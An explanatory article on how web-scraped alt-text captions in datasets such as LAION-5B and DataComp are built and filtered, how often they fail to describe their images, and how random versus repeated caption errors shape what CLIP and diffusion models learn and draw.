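# How noisy web-scraped captions shape what image models learn and reproduce

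## Where the captions come from and how models train on them

Image models are machine-learning systems that recognise what a picture shows or produce new pictures from a written description. Most of the well-known ones learned from image-text pairs, each made up of a picture and text that accompanied it on a web page. Developers collect hundreds of millions or billions of these pairs automatically, because nobody could describe that many pictures by hand. The text, called a web caption, is whatever a person typed or a program inserted when the page went up. Much of it describes the picture poorly or not at all. Some of it is advertising, some is abuse, and some only repeats words printed in the picture. Many pictures also carry the visible watermark of a stock-photo agency. Models trained on these pairs learn the defects too, which then show up in what the models recognise and draw.

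Take a shop that sells heart-shaped sunglasses. Its web page includes a photograph by means of an image tag, the piece of HTML code that tells a browser which file to display. With the web address left out, the tag looks roughly like this:

`<img src="…" alt="Heart Shaped Sunnies - Chynna Dolls Swimwear">`

The part after `alt` is the alt text. Browsers show it when the picture fails to load, screen readers read it aloud to blind visitors, and search engines use it to index the picture. *Models All The Way Down*, an investigation of training data by Buschek and Thorp, prints this pair as an example from LAION-5B, a public list of 5.85 billion pairs. Each entry in the list contains an identifier, the picture's web address, the text, the height and width, and a few automatic scores. Anyone training a model on the pair has to download the photograph from the shop's server, and the alt text then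 serves as its description. The first three words describe the product, but the rest is the shop's name, so "Swimwear" would be there even if nobody in the picture wore any.

### Why people write alt text

Site owners write alt text to help visitors who use screen readers and to attract traffic from search engines. Google says it uses alt text, along with computer vision and the content of the page, to work out what an image is about. For a photograph of a puppy, it recommends "Dalmatian puppy playing fetch" and advises against a string of keywords that starts "puppy dog baby dog pup pups puppies doggies" and later includes cheap dog food.

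People write alt text for screen readers and for search ranking, and neither purpose requires a description of the picture. Screen-reader users can already read the page around the image, so good alt text often supplies what the page lacks, such as a person's name or, for an image that works as a button, where the button leads. Alt text written for search uses the words customers type, which are brand and product names as often as visible things. Buschek and Thorp counted about 140 million LAION-5B pairs from the shop platform Shopify, whose users often write with search ranking in mind. Another 155 million come from Pinterest, which builds the captions on its pages from alt text. The presentation-sharing site SlidePlayer accounts for 72 million and seems to generate its alt text automatically from the words on the slides.

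Much alt text serves neither purpose. HTTP Archive's annual survey of the web's code found in 2025 that about 8.5% of alt texts end in a file extension such as .jpg, typically because authoring software had inserted the file name. About half of all images had an empty alt text or one under ten characters. WebAIM, an accessibility organisation, found that 18.5% of the images on a million home pages had no alt text that year. Of the images that had it, 11% had alt text that was something like "image", "blank" or a file name, or that repeated the text next to the image. *The WebAIM Million Report 2026* (Lancaster and Cutmore, 2026) found that the share of images without alt text had fallen slightly, but more than one image in four still had missing, repetitive or questionable alt text.

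### From web pages to a dataset

*LAION-400M* (Schuhmann, Vencu and colleagues, 2021) describes how LAION, a German non-profit, built the first large public collection of image-text pairs. The team started from Common Crawl, a public archive that has crawled the web since 2008 and whose recent snapshots each cover about three billion pages. They extracted every image tag with alt text from its metadata files and downloaded the images. They dropped pairs with fewer than five characters of text or an image file smaller than 5 kilobytes, and removed duplicates by comparing web addresses and alt texts. These rules are crude, since they reject the alt text "cat" but accept "IMG00023.JPG".

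The last step was meant to remove bad pairs that the crude rules had missed. CLIP, a model that OpenAI released in 2021, converts a picture or a text into a list of numbers (a vector). It was trained to make the vectors of matching pictures and texts point in similar directions. The CLIP score of a pair is the cosine of the angle between its two vectors. The team computed this score for every pair and discarded those below 0.3, a threshold they chose by looking at examples. About 413 million pairs remained.

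*LAION-5B* (Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues, 2022) used the same approach on a larger scale and added a language detector, which sorted the alt texts into English, other languages and undetermined. Basic cleaning left about 50 billion images. CLIP filtering, with a threshold of 0.28 for English text and 0.26 for everything else, removed around 90% of them and left 5.85 billion pairs. The English part, LAION-2B-en, has 2.32 billion pairs. Its captions include "Green Apple Chair", for an armchair shaped like an apple, and "sun snow dog". The team left most offensive material in place and attached scores for likely pornography and likely watermarks so that users could do their own filtering.

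The exact cut-off matters a great deal because so much data sits near it. Buschek and Thorp found that 16% of LAION-5B lies within 0.01 of the cut-off. Raising it by 0.01 would have removed 937 million pairs.

Gadre, Ilharco and colleagues (2023), in *DataComp*, built a still larger pool and, unlike LAION, published it without CLIP filtering. They extracted image addresses with non-empty alt text from every Common Crawl snapshot between 2014 and 2022, yielding about 88 billion distinct candidates. They tried to download 40 billion of these and obtained 16.8 billion. Classifiers for unsafe text and explicit pictures removed about 19%, leaving 13.6 billion. The team then deleted near-copies of pictures in their test sets, leaving 13.1 billion, and took a random 12.8 billion of those and blurred the faces to make CommonPool. In the DataComp benchmark, researchers compete to choose the best subset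 of CommonPool for training a CLIP model.

Its standard CLIP filter keeps the top 30% of the pool by score, or 3.8 billion pairs. According to Hong, Kohno and colleagues (2024) in *Who's in and who's out?*, the threshold is 0.281 when the smaller of two OpenAI models does the scoring and 0.243 when the larger one does. Because of how CLIP learns, a score means little unless you know which model produced it.

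### Learning to match pictures with captions

OpenAI's researchers first trained a model to write each picture's caption. It learned slowly, which *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim et al., 2021) attributes to the wide variety of descriptions, comments and related text that accompany pictures on the web. The researchers then switched to an easier task, in which the model matches each picture in a batch to its caption. In their comparison, this contrastive objective was four times as efficient as even the simpler task of predicting the caption's words without their order.

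For a batch of $N$ pairs, let $s_{ij}$ be the cosine similarity between picture $i$ and caption $j$. The true pairs are those with $i = j$. The loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, is

$$L = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j} e^{s_{ij}/\tau}} + \log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j} e^{s_{ji}/\tau}}\right)$$

The first fraction is the probability the model assigns to the right caption for picture $i$, out of all the captions in the batch. The second is the probability it assigns to the right picture for caption $i$. The temperature $\tau$ controls how much a small difference in similarity changes the probabilities. OpenAI started it at 0.07 and let training adjust it.

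This example batch has three image-caption pairs, with invented similarities and $\tau = 0.1$. In the third, a photograph of a garden has only a file name as its alt text.

| | "Heart Shaped Sunnies…" | "Dalmatian puppy playing fetch" | "IMG00023.JPG" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunglasses photo | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Puppy photo | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| Garden photo | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Dividing the first row by 0.1 gives 3, 1 and 1.5, and the exponentials of these are 20.1, 2.7 and 4.5. The right caption therefore gets a probability of 20.1 out of 27.3, or 0.74, and adds 0.31 to the loss (the negative logarithm of 0.74). The puppy row gives the same result. In the garden row the three captions tie, so the right one gets a probability of one third and adds 1.10. The table is symmetric, so the columns give the same losses as the rows, and the average is 0.57.

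Training then adjusts both encoders, the parts of CLIP that produce the vectors, to raise the three similarities on the diagonal and lower the other six. The further a true pair's probability falls below 1, the harder training pushes on that pair. The shortfall is 0.26 each for the sunglasses and the puppy and 0.67 for the garden, so the pair with the useless caption pulls on the encoders about two and a half times as hard as either good pair. The formula makes no allowance for a caption that was wrong from the start. Real batches are much larger than this one. OpenAI used 32,768 pairs, which gives over a billion similarities at every step.

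CLIP's training loss depends on how a true pair scores relative to the mismatched pairs in its batch, not on whether it reaches a fixed value. This helps explain why a score around 0.3 can count as a good match, and why the threshold that keeps a given share of pairs differs between CLIP models. A filter built on CLIP scores therefore keeps the pairs that one particular model, itself trained on unpublished web captions, scores above the threshold.

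### Learning to draw from captions

Most image generators of the past few years are diffusion models, which learn to remove noise. In each training step a program takes a picture $x$ with its caption $c$ and mixes the picture with random noise $\epsilon$ to get $z = \alpha x + \sigma\epsilon$, where the weights $\alpha$ and $\sigma$ range from almost clean to almost pure noise. The network receives $z$ and $c$ and estimates the noise. Training minimises the average squared error

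$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \epsilon_\theta(z, c) - \epsilon \rVert^2$$

where $\epsilon_\theta(z,c)$ is the network's estimate. To generate a picture, the program starts from pure noise, gives the network a prompt in place of the caption, and takes away a little of the estimated noise at a time.

Learning to remove noise from captioned pictures teaches a diffusion model which pictures go with which words, because a noisy picture could have come from many originals. The estimate with the smallest average error blends these originals, weighting each by how often it occurs with the caption in the training data. A sampler that uses these estimates to reach a clean picture produces each kind of picture about as often as the data paired it with the caption. It draws from $p(x \mid c)$, the distribution of pictures given the caption. If a tenth of the pictures captioned "sunglasses" showed a shop logo,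 an accurate model given that caption would draw the logo a tenth of the time. A diffusion model has to account for the whole picture, including the background and overlaid marks, whereas CLIP can rely on whatever features distinguish one caption from another.

In practice users rarely sample from $p(x \mid c)$ as it stands, since the pictures follow the prompt too loosely. They add guidance. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, blank out the caption in a random share of the training steps, so that the same network also learns to estimate noise for pictures in general, $\epsilon_\theta(z)$. At each sampling step they then use

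$$\tilde{\epsilon} = (1 + w)\,\epsilon_\theta(z, c) - w\,\epsilon_\theta(z)$$

With $w = 0$ this is the ordinary captioned model. A larger $w$ moves the image further in the direction that the caption shifts it. Some papers, such as *Implementing and Experimenting with Diffusion Models for Text-to-Image Generation* (2022), use $s = 1 + w$ instead, so the formula becomes $\epsilon_\theta(z) + s\,(\epsilon_\theta(z,c) - \epsilon_\theta(z))$. According to the textbook *Generative Models* (2026), stronger guidance makes samples match the prompt more closely but reduces their variety.

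Guidance aims, roughly, at a distribution proportional to $p(x \mid c)\,\bigl(p(x \mid c)/p(x)\bigr)^{w}$. The ratio in the brackets is above 1 for anything more common with the caption than without it. Suppose 20% of the pictures captioned "sunglasses" show a beach, against 2% of all pictures. The ratio is 10 for beach pictures and about 0.82 for the rest. With $w = 1$ the beach share rises from 20% to about 75%, and with $w = 3$ it passes 99%. Real samplers only approximate this distribution, so the percentages are illustrative, but the direction of the shift is general. Guidance exaggerates whatever appeared with a word in the training data, whether or not it is part of the word's meaning.

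### Which models learned from which data

OpenAI trained CLIP on 400 million image-text pairs, which it collected by searching for text containing any of 500,000 queries, with at most 20,000 pairs per query. It never released the pairs, so most replications of CLIP rely on open collections, especially LAION's, as the textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) notes. The LAION-5B team reports that the open image generator Stable Diffusion was trained on LAION-2B-en and two smaller selections from LAION-5B, and that Google's generator Imagen drew on LAION-400M. According to Buschek and Thorp, the commercial generator Midjourney was also trained partly on LAION-5B. LAION had recommended LAION-5B for academic research only.

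Little is publicly documented about other training sets. Google did not publish the image-caption pairs it used to train its recognition models ALIGN (1.8 billion pairs) and BASIC (6.6 billion), and most companies that sell image models today do not publish their training sets either. Auditors therefore mostly study LAION and CommonPool, which outsiders can open, and their findings apply directly only to models trained on those sets.

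Gadre and colleagues applied LAION-2B-en's filtering rule to their own pool of image-caption pairs, then trained one CLIP model on 130 million of the resulting pairs and another on 130 million pairs from LAION. The models scored 55.3% and 55.7% on ImageNet, a standard test of object recognition. The two teams had separately extracted and cleaned pairs from the same archive, Common Crawl, and ended up with nearly interchangeable data, so it is reasonable to expect similar faults in other collections built from Common Crawl's alt text. A private set from other sources, or one whose captions a company has rewritten, could differ a good deal.

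## How many captions fail to describe their image

Estimates of the share of web captions that fail to describe their image range from about 5% to about 90%. The estimates come from different collections and use different definitions of failure. Each counting method also catches only some of the ways a caption can be wrong.

### What can be wrong with a caption

Some captions describe nothing, such as the word "blank" or a file name. Product codes are usually just as useless, but there are exceptions. In *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) searched training data for labels including "707320", which refers to a version of the Boeing 707.

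Captions written for search engines are often partly true. For example, Google warns against a keyword string that describes a photograph of a puppy well enough but also mentions cheap dog food, which the photograph doesn't show.

Other captions are true but can't be checked by looking at the image. Udandarao and colleagues had GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, describe a "1993 Volvo 240 Sedan", and the description includes a 2.3-litre engine and a choice of two transmissions. A dealer's advertisement might well include the same details, which a photograph of a parked car doesn't show. The names, dates and places that people attach to holiday pictures can't be checked by looking either. A name can still become useful for training if it appears with enough pictures of the same face or building, but the date of one birthday party probably never will.

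Other caption text is about the web page, such as the shop's name in the sunglasses caption or where a button leads. Captions that repeat the words printed in the picture, as SlidePlayer's do, are called parrot captions.

A non-English caption is a defect only for some models. About 60% of LAION-5B is outside its English subset. "Chaise pomme verte" would describe the apple-shaped armchair as well as its actual caption, "Green Apple Chair", but would be of little use to a model that learns only from English text.

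The last kind of failure is a mismatch, where the caption describes something other than the image. LAION publishes links to images rather than the images themselves, so an accurate caption can become a mismatch later. If a swimwear shop replaces a photograph of sunglasses with one of a bikini at the same address, anyone who downloads the pair afterwards gets a bikini labelled as sunglasses.

### Counting from the text alone

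The simplest counts of poor captions use only the alt text, without checking it against the image. HTTP Archive's *Accessibility* (2025), which covers home and inner pages from a crawl of 17 million sites, reports that between 13% and 14% of images had no alt attribute and 30% had an empty one. Roughly another 20% had alt text of ten characters or fewer, which is more than a third of the images that had any text. Length doesn't show whether a caption is accurate, though. "Dalmatian" has only nine characters but is a good caption for a photograph of a Dalmatian, and a fluent sentence about the wrong dog would not be counted as short.

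Hong and colleagues cite an older edition of WebAIM's survey as evidence that alt text is unreliable. In that edition, 22.1% of images on the home pages of the million most popular websites had no alt text, and 10.9% of the images with alt text had non-descriptive text such as "text" or "blank". WebAIM has repeated the survey every year since 2019, and its percentages for "questionable or repetitive" alt text are mostly higher than 10.9%. This may be because that category also includes alt text identical to the words beside the picture or to a neighbouring picture's alt text.

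| Edition | Images per home page | No alt text | Questionable or repetitive, among images with alt text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 36.7 | 33.6% | 16.8% |
| 2024 | 55.6 | 21.6% | 14.6% |
| 2025 | 58.6 | 18.5% | 13.4% |
| 2026 | 66.6 | slightly lower | 10.8% |

The 10.8% for 2026 comes from Wissiak's *Unpacking the WebAIM Million report*. Wissiak also reports that 53.1% of home pages had at least one image without alt text, down from 55.5% the year before. The other 2026 entries come from Lancaster and Cutmore. In the 2025 edition, about 11% of all images had questionable alt text. Together with the images that had no alt text, they make up the "nearly one third" of images that WebAIM considers faulty.

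These percentages are not error rates for training data. LAION and DataComp collect only images that have alt text, so the images in the third column of the table are excluded. Repetitive alt text can also be a good caption. If a shop puts a product's name both under the photograph and in the alt text, screen-reader users hear it twice, but the name still fits the picture. The percentages also miss some bad captions, because WebAIM's automated checker looks for telltale words and duplicates and cannot detect alt text that describes the wrong thing. The survey covers only home pages, while many product photographs are on other pages of a site.

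### Comparing the caption with the picture

Udandarao and colleagues studied how a model's accuracy on a concept depends on how many training pairs include it, so they counted the pairs in which both the picture and the caption contain the concept. They started from 4,029 concepts, taken from 27 datasets that researchers use to test image models. Most are objects, such as "goldfish", and the rest include scenes, textures and activities.

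To search the captions by word, the team used a language-processing program to pick out the nouns in each one, reduce them to their dictionary form and index them. A caption matched a concept of several words, such as "pink primrose", only if it contained all of them, though they did not have to be adjacent. To find concepts in the images, the team used RAM++, a model that tags pictures from a list. They gave it a short description of each concept, written by GPT-4, which helped it allow for synonyms. The team found the tags clearly better at a confidence threshold of 0.7 than at 0.5 or 0.6.

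They then compared the two lists for every pair and counted the pair as misaligned if the lists had no concept in common. As a check, they judged by eye whether the caption was irrelevant to the image in 200 random pairs from each of four datasets.

| Dataset | Misaligned pairs | Share of dataset | Share judged irrelevant by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| CC-3M | 557,683 | 16.81% | 18% |
| CC-12M | 2,143,784 | 17.25% | 14.5% |
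| YFCC-15M | 5,409,248 | 36.48% | 40.5% |
| LAION-Aesthetics | 23,104,076 | 14.34% | not checked |
| LAION-400M | 21,996,097 | 5.31% | 7% |

YFCC-15M comes from the photo-sharing site Flickr, where people tend to caption a picture with its occasion or background. Udandarao and colleagues attribute its high rate of mismatched captions to this habit and to the lack of any filter for text quality. CC-3M's captions had been heavily cleaned, which removed proper names and left only common nouns, yet a sixth of them still failed to describe their image. Cleaning makes a caption read more like a description but does not ensure that it matches its image.

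LAION-400M has by far the lowest rate, 5.31%, which still amounts to 22 million pairs. Its builders had already applied CLIP filtering to remove mismatched captions, so the figure is a poor guide to the rate in raw alt text. It is unclear why the rate is nearly three times as high in LAION-Aesthetics, a selection of attractive pictures from the larger LAION lists. The tag list was built around recognition tests, so paintings and art prints may get fewer tags.

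The matching rule is lenient because it requires only one shared concept. A puppy photograph with the keyword string would pass on "dog" alone, even though the string also mentions cheap dog food. Words with several meanings can also produce accidental matches. Udandarao and colleagues list "watch", "bear", "park" and "cloud" among the ambiguous concepts, and a caption about cloud storage could match a landscape with clouds.

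The rule also requires the caption to contain the concept's exact word, so a synonym or misspelling doesn't count as a match. If a picture contains none of the 4,029 concepts, the pair counts as misaligned however good its caption is. Udandarao and colleagues acknowledge that exact word matching and tagging mistakes may account for some of the misalignment they report. The rule's strictness raises the misalignment total and its leniency lowers it, and nobody knows how nearly these errors cancel out.

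The hand check gives some support to the program's totals, but the samples are small. Seven percent of 200 is 14 pairs, which is consistent with a true rate of about 4% to 11%. CC-3M and CC-12M rank in opposite orders in the program's figures and the human ones, a difference well within sampling error, while YFCC-15M is clearly separate from them in both. Even where the totals agree, the program and the annotators may have flagged different pairs. The program could flag a few million good captions, miss a few million bad ones, and still arrive at the right percentage.

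### Human judgement and CLIP scores

People can notice things a program cannot, such as irony or a caption that belongs to a neighbouring picture, but they can check far fewer pairs. Udandarao and colleagues cite earlier work that found similarly small samples representative of large web datasets. That is plausible for faults that affect a tenth of the pairs, but it doesn't hold for rare ones. If one caption in a thousand had a particular defect, a random sample of 200 would have an 82% chance of containing none, yet LAION-5B would contain almost six million. Raters also lack the facts to judge some captions. They can't tell, for example, whether the name under a stranger's portrait is right.

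CLIP scores can be computed for billions of image-caption pairs, and the resulting figures are much higher. Filtering by CLIP score removed around 90% of LAION-5B's candidates and removes 70% of CommonPool. Neither figure measures how many captions are bad. The CommonPool filter is set to drop 70% of pairs, so it would drop that share even if every caption were perfect. The 90% depends on the thresholds the LAION team chose.

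LAION-5B's scores have no gap between good and bad pairs where a threshold could go, which makes it harder to tell how many captions fail. Many pairs score close to the cut-off, and those just above it are much like those just below. CLIP also makes mistakes. It tends to score parrot captions highly, and it can give a low score to a correct caption about something it never learned. Hong and colleagues observe that people use these scores to obtain "alignment" between image and text, a term that is neither well defined nor well measured. They add that OpenAI's documentation for CLIP placed every deployed use out of scope, and they regard building training sets for deployed models as such a use.

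Whether the sunglasses pair counts as a mismatch depends on the method. Its 44-character caption has no placeholder word or file extension, so it would pass a text check. It also passed CLIP filtering, since it is in LAION-5B. A rater asked whether the caption is irrelevant to the image would say no, because half of it describes the sunglasses, but one asked whether the picture supports every word would probably reject it because of the shop's name. Concept matching could accept or reject it, depending on whether the list contains "heart" or another word from the caption and whether the tagger finds that concept in the photograph.

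### True captions that teach little

All of these methods look for captions that are wrong or empty, but an accurate caption can also be nearly useless for training. "Photo", for example, is true of most pictures on the web. CLIP is trained to match captions to pictures within a batch, and OpenAI used batches of 32,768 pairs. If a caption fits every picture in the batch equally well, the model has a one in 32,768 chance of picking the right one, and the caption-to-image half of the loss is the natural logarithm of 32,768, about 10.4. A caption of random letters that fitted no picture better than another would give the same loss. What a model learns from a caption depends on how well the caption distinguishes its picture from others, and neither a concept list nor a rater looking at one pair at a time measures that.

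Model developers increasingly treat thin captions as a separate problem from mismatched ones. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) say in *FineViT* that the image-text pairs in collections such as LAION-400M are often misaligned, and that the text is brief and lacks detail. They gathered about 1.8 billion images from LAION, DataComp, CC-12M, YFCC-15M and other sources, and used models to recaption them all. If only 5% to 7% of LAION-400M's captions are irrelevant, mismatches alone would hardly justify replacing the rest.

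In *CLIP Is Shortsighted*, Lavoie, Mahmoud and colleagues (2026) call the captions in LAION-5B and CC-12M short, formulaic and noisy. They argue that a model trained on such text learns to attend to the most prominent object and to the first few words. Even careful short captions leave out most of a picture. The human-written captions in COCO, a standard test set, average 13.5 tokens (words or pieces of words), such as "A black Honda motorcycle parked in front of a garage". The detailed descriptions of photographs in DOCCI average 141.5 tokens.

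Lavoie and colleagues tested four CLIP-style models, from OpenAI, Google and the open-source OpenCLIP project, on matching DOCCI's photographs to the first two sentences of their descriptions, the first of which is usually a summary. Adding the uninformative sentence "This is a photo." to the front lowered all four models' accuracy. Swapping the two original sentences also lowered it, even though the information stayed the same, and Google's SigLIP2 lost the most, 8.5%. All four models had trained mainly on single-sentence captions, which fits the explanation that short captions caused these drops, but the comparison included no model trained from the start on long captions.

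## Random and systematic caption errors in training

Two datasets with the same share of inaccurate captions can produce quite different models, because the harm depends heavily on whether the errors are scattered across all sorts of pictures or repeat the same mistake. Scattered errors largely stop mattering once a dataset is large enough, as developers often argue about caption errors in general, but repeated errors continue to matter.

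### The claim that scale makes up for noise

*Scaling Up Visual and Vision-Language Representation Learning With Noisy Text Supervision* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2021) describes Google's ALIGN, a recognition model that learns in much the same way as CLIP. Google collected 1.8 billion training pairs by following the recipe behind CC-3M, a set of about 3 million heavily cleaned pairs, but leaving out most of the cleaning steps. The sample printed in the paper includes a fine caption, "motorcycle front wheel", and a poor one, "thumbnail for version as of 21". ALIGN still scored 76.4% on ImageNet without training on any of its labelled pictures, just ahead of CLIP's 76.2%.

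Jia and colleagues also measured how much extra data it takes to offset the noise. They trained the same model design on random samples of ALIGN's pairs and on CC-3M. They then tested how well each model matched COCO's test pictures with their captions, and how often the training picture it found most similar to an ImageNet test picture belonged to the same class.

| Training data | Right caption ranked first (COCO) | Right picture ranked first (COCO) | Nearest picture has the right class (ImageNet) |
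|---|---|---|---|
| 3 million cleaned pairs (CC-3M) | 18.9% | 15.5% | 48.7% |
| 3 million ALIGN pairs | 8.1% | 6.3% | 41.3% |
| 6 million ALIGN pairs | 15.8% | 11.9% | 47.9% |
| 12 million ALIGN pairs | 23.8% | 17.5% | 51.4% |

With the same number of training pairs, noisy data gave much worse results than clean data. Matching the clean data took two to four times as many noisy pairs, which was worthwhile because raw alt text is so cheap to collect. The gains tapered off as the dataset grew. Going from a tenth of ALIGN's pairs to all of them raised caption matching from 52.0% to 55.4%, and the same increase raised a smaller model's score only from 36.7% to 37.4%.

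*On Hate Scaling Laws for Data-Swamps* (Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues, 2023) criticises this reasoning, which it calls the "scale beats noise" narrative, for treating size as a substitute for careful curation, as if correct captions could average out the wrong ones. In the paper's audit, hateful text made up a larger share of LAION-2B-en than of the much smaller LAION-400M. Jia and colleagues had themselves warned that harmful alt text could reinforce harms and that developers might need to rebalance the data.

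The two groups address partly different questions, since the ALIGN experiment measures average performance on ordinary pictures, while Birhane and colleagues are concerned with what a model learns about particular words and people. An error that barely affects average performance can still badly distort what the model learns about one word.

### Random errors in an image generator

Suppose that a share $e$ of the captions landed on their pictures by pure chance, as if someone had shuffled them. Let $p(x \mid c)$ be the distribution of pictures that correctly go with caption $c$, and $p(x)$ the distribution of all pictures in the collection. A pair with caption $c$ is correct with probability $1-e$. Otherwise its picture is a random draw from the whole collection. A diffusion model trained on these pairs therefore learns

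$$q(x \mid c) = (1-e)\,p(x \mid c) + e\,p(x)$$

More data does not change $e$. With ten times as many pairs, the model learns the same mixture more precisely, and without guidance it would still draw an unrelated picture in a share $e$ of its attempts. So random errors don't strictly average out. They are fairly harmless because they all pull the model towards $p(x)$, and guidance pushes the output away from it.

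To illustrate how strongly guidance favors pictures that match the caption, suppose 30% of captions are random, accordions appear in 0.1% of all pictures, and every correct "accordion" caption belongs to a picture of an accordion. Among pictures captioned "accordion", the share that really show one is $0.7 + 0.3 \times 0.001$, or 70.03%. Guidance with weight $w$ multiplies the probability of each kind of picture by $(q(x \mid c)/p(x))^w$ and then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. The ratio $q(x \mid c)/p(x)$ is $0.7003/0.001$, or about 700, for accordion pictures and $0.2997/0.999$, or 0.3, for all others.

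With $w = 3$, the accordion pictures get a weight of $0.7003 \times 700^3$, or about 240 million, and the unrelated pictures get $0.2997 \times 0.3^3$, or about 0.008. The unrelated pictures' share of the output falls from 30% to roughly three in a hundred billion. Even with $w = 1$, it falls to about one in 5,500.

Real generators are less reliable than this, because samplers only approximate the formula and the network's estimates are imperfect. But the formula explains how a generator can follow prompts well even when a large minority of its training captions are wrong.

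### Repeated errors under the same guidance

Now suppose the error has a pattern. A logo appears in 30% of the pictures captioned with a certain phrase and in 2% of all pictures (these numbers are also invented). The ratio is 15 for pictures with the logo and about 0.71 for those without it. As with the beach pictures captioned "sunglasses", guidance raises the share, here the share of pictures with the logo, to 90% with $w = 1$ and to more than 99.9% with $w = 3$.

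In both examples, the fault affects about 30% of the pictures with the caption. Guidance removes the unrelated pictures because they are less common with the word "accordion" than without it, but it makes the logo appear more often because the logo is more common with its phrase than without. A bigger dataset of the same kind doesn't change the 30% and 2% rates, so the model only learns the association more reliably. Correct captions elsewhere in the dataset help only if they change those rates, for example by adding many pictures that have the phrase but no logo.

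For a repeated error to show up in generated images, a prompt must also trigger it. A generator will probably link file names such as "IMG00023.JPG" with snapshots, since they mostly accompany photos straight from a camera, but hardly anyone types a file name as a prompt. Stock agencies' watermarks are more of a problem because the captions of watermarked images can contain phrases that people do use in prompts.

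Many real caption errors fall between random and systematic. If a swimwear shop's caption for sunglasses is attached to a photo of a bikini, the image is wrong for the caption, but it is not a random image from the web. Across many shops, mistakes like this would lead a model to associate "sunglasses" slightly with beachwear.

### What CLIP learns from each kind of error

CLIP doesn't draw pictures, so it needs an argument of its own. For a picture $x$, a training batch contains the caption that came with it and $N-1$ captions that came with other pictures. Imagine a guesser who knows all the true probabilities and has to pick the real caption. The real one is a draw from $p(c \mid x)$ and each of the others is a draw from $p(c)$, the overall distribution of captions. By Bayes' rule, the probability that caption $j$ is the real one is

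$$\frac{r(x,c_j)}{\sum_k r(x,c_k)}, \qquad r(x,c) = \frac{p(x,c)}{p(x)\,p(c)}$$

CLIP's loss is smallest when its own probabilities, $e^{s_j/\tau}/\sum_k e^{s_k/\tau}$, equal these, so the ideal similarity is

$$s(x,c) = \tau \log r(x,c) + \text{constant}$$

Matching captions to pictures gives the same result as matching pictures to captions. The ratio $r$ equals 1 when a picture and a caption occur together as often as they would by chance, and it is above 1 when they occur together more often. Real encoders only approximate the ideal, because a cosine must lie between −1 and 1 and each vector has a limited number of entries.

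If a share $e$ of the captions is random, the ratio becomes $(1-e)\,r + e$. The effect with $e = 0.3$ looks like this:

| True ratio | Its logarithm | Ratio with 30% random captions | Its logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6.91 | 700.3 | 6.55 |
| 10 | 2.30 | 7.3 | 1.99 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.1 | −2.30 | 0.37 | −0.99 |
| 0.001 | −6.91 | 0.30 | −1.20 |

Random errors don't change how captions rank for a picture, so a model that picks the best caption would still pick the same one. The scores of good matches fall very little. Random errors mostly make it harder to tell a caption that never fits a picture from one that seldom fits.

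This table describes a model with unlimited data. With limited data, random errors also slow learning. Pareek, Oh and Du (2025), in *Understanding the Gain from Data Filtering in Multimodal Contrastive Learning*, calculated the effect for a simplified CLIP with linear encoders, where a share $\eta$ of $n$ pairs match and the rest are paired at random. The error in what the model learns grows in proportion to $1/(\eta\sqrt{n})$. To do as well with 30% mismatched pairs as with none, the model needs $1/0.7^2$, or about twice, as many pairs. With 90% mismatched, it needs a hundred times as many. In a run on 10 million synthetic pairs, the error followed the $1/\eta$ pattern until the matched share became too small for the amount of data.

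In the ALIGN experiment, matching the results of CC-3M took two to four times as much noisy data. This fits the formula if the share of correct captions in ALIGN's data was 50% to 70% of the share in CC-3M. This is only a rough check, because the cleaning of CC-3M changed more than the number of mismatched captions.

A repeated error affects the ratio differently. One example is the shop that ends its captions with "Chynna Dolls Swimwear". If "swimwear" occurs in one caption in 10,000, and swimwear shops put it on 5% of all sunglasses photographs, the ratio for sunglasses and "swimwear" is 500, with a logarithm of 6.2. If 40% of real swimwear photographs have the word, their ratio is 4,000, with a logarithm of 8.3. For a garden photograph that has the word a tenth as often as chance would give, the logarithm is −2.3. At the temperature ALIGN settled on, about 1/64, the sunglasses photographs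 would score about 0.03 below the swimwear photographs for "swimwear" and 0.13 above the garden photograph. These shares are invented, but adding more pairs in the same proportions would not change the scores.

The "noisy" data behind the ALIGN result had already lost some of its most regular errors, which matters for interpreting that result. Jia and colleagues discarded every alt text shared by more than ten images, such as "1920x1080" and "alt_img", and texts of fewer than three words or more than twenty. Their filter would miss a shop's name repeated across captions, though, because full captions such as "Heart Shaped Sunnies - Chynna Dolls Swimwear" would still differ from product to product.

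### Adding random errors on purpose

Chen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Slight Corruption in Pre-training Data Makes Better Diffusion Models*, tested random errors by training more than 50 diffusion models on data they had deliberately corrupted. Some models learned from ImageNet, which has class labels instead of captions, and others from CC-3M. In the main runs, the team gave between 0% and 20% of the ImageNet pictures a random wrong label, or swapped captions between randomly chosen CC-3M pairs. Each model generated 50,000 pictures at each of several guidance settings. To evaluate them, the team mainly used FID, the distance between the statistics of generated and real pictures, where lower is better.

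A small share of wrong labels improved the results. With 2.5% of the ImageNet labels wrong, the model reached an FID of 8.98 after 150,000 training steps, against 10.12 for the model trained on clean labels. The model with wrong labels was slightly behind at 50,000 steps but ahead at every later checkpoint. Errors in up to 7.5% of the pairs generally helped. Beyond that, almost every measure got worse, although some stayed better than the clean model's.

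The mixture formula predicts that guidance will remove most of the harm from random errors, but it doesn't predict a benefit. Chen and colleagues argue that the benefit arises because a little disturbance keeps the model from fitting its training pictures too closely, which makes its output more varied and closer to the true distribution. They prove a version of this for a simplified model in which each class is a bell-shaped cloud of points.

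Comparisons with other kinds of disturbance support this explanation. In one set of ImageNet runs, the model trained on clean labels had an FID of 9.44. Wrong labels that stayed the same throughout training lowered it to 8.44, and wrong labels redrawn during training lowered it to 8.13. Label smoothing, a standard way to discourage overconfidence, reached a similar 8.49. Adding random noise to the vector that represents the label did best, at 6.91. Wrong captions therefore seem to have no special value, and developers can get a larger benefit of the same kind without damaging any captions.

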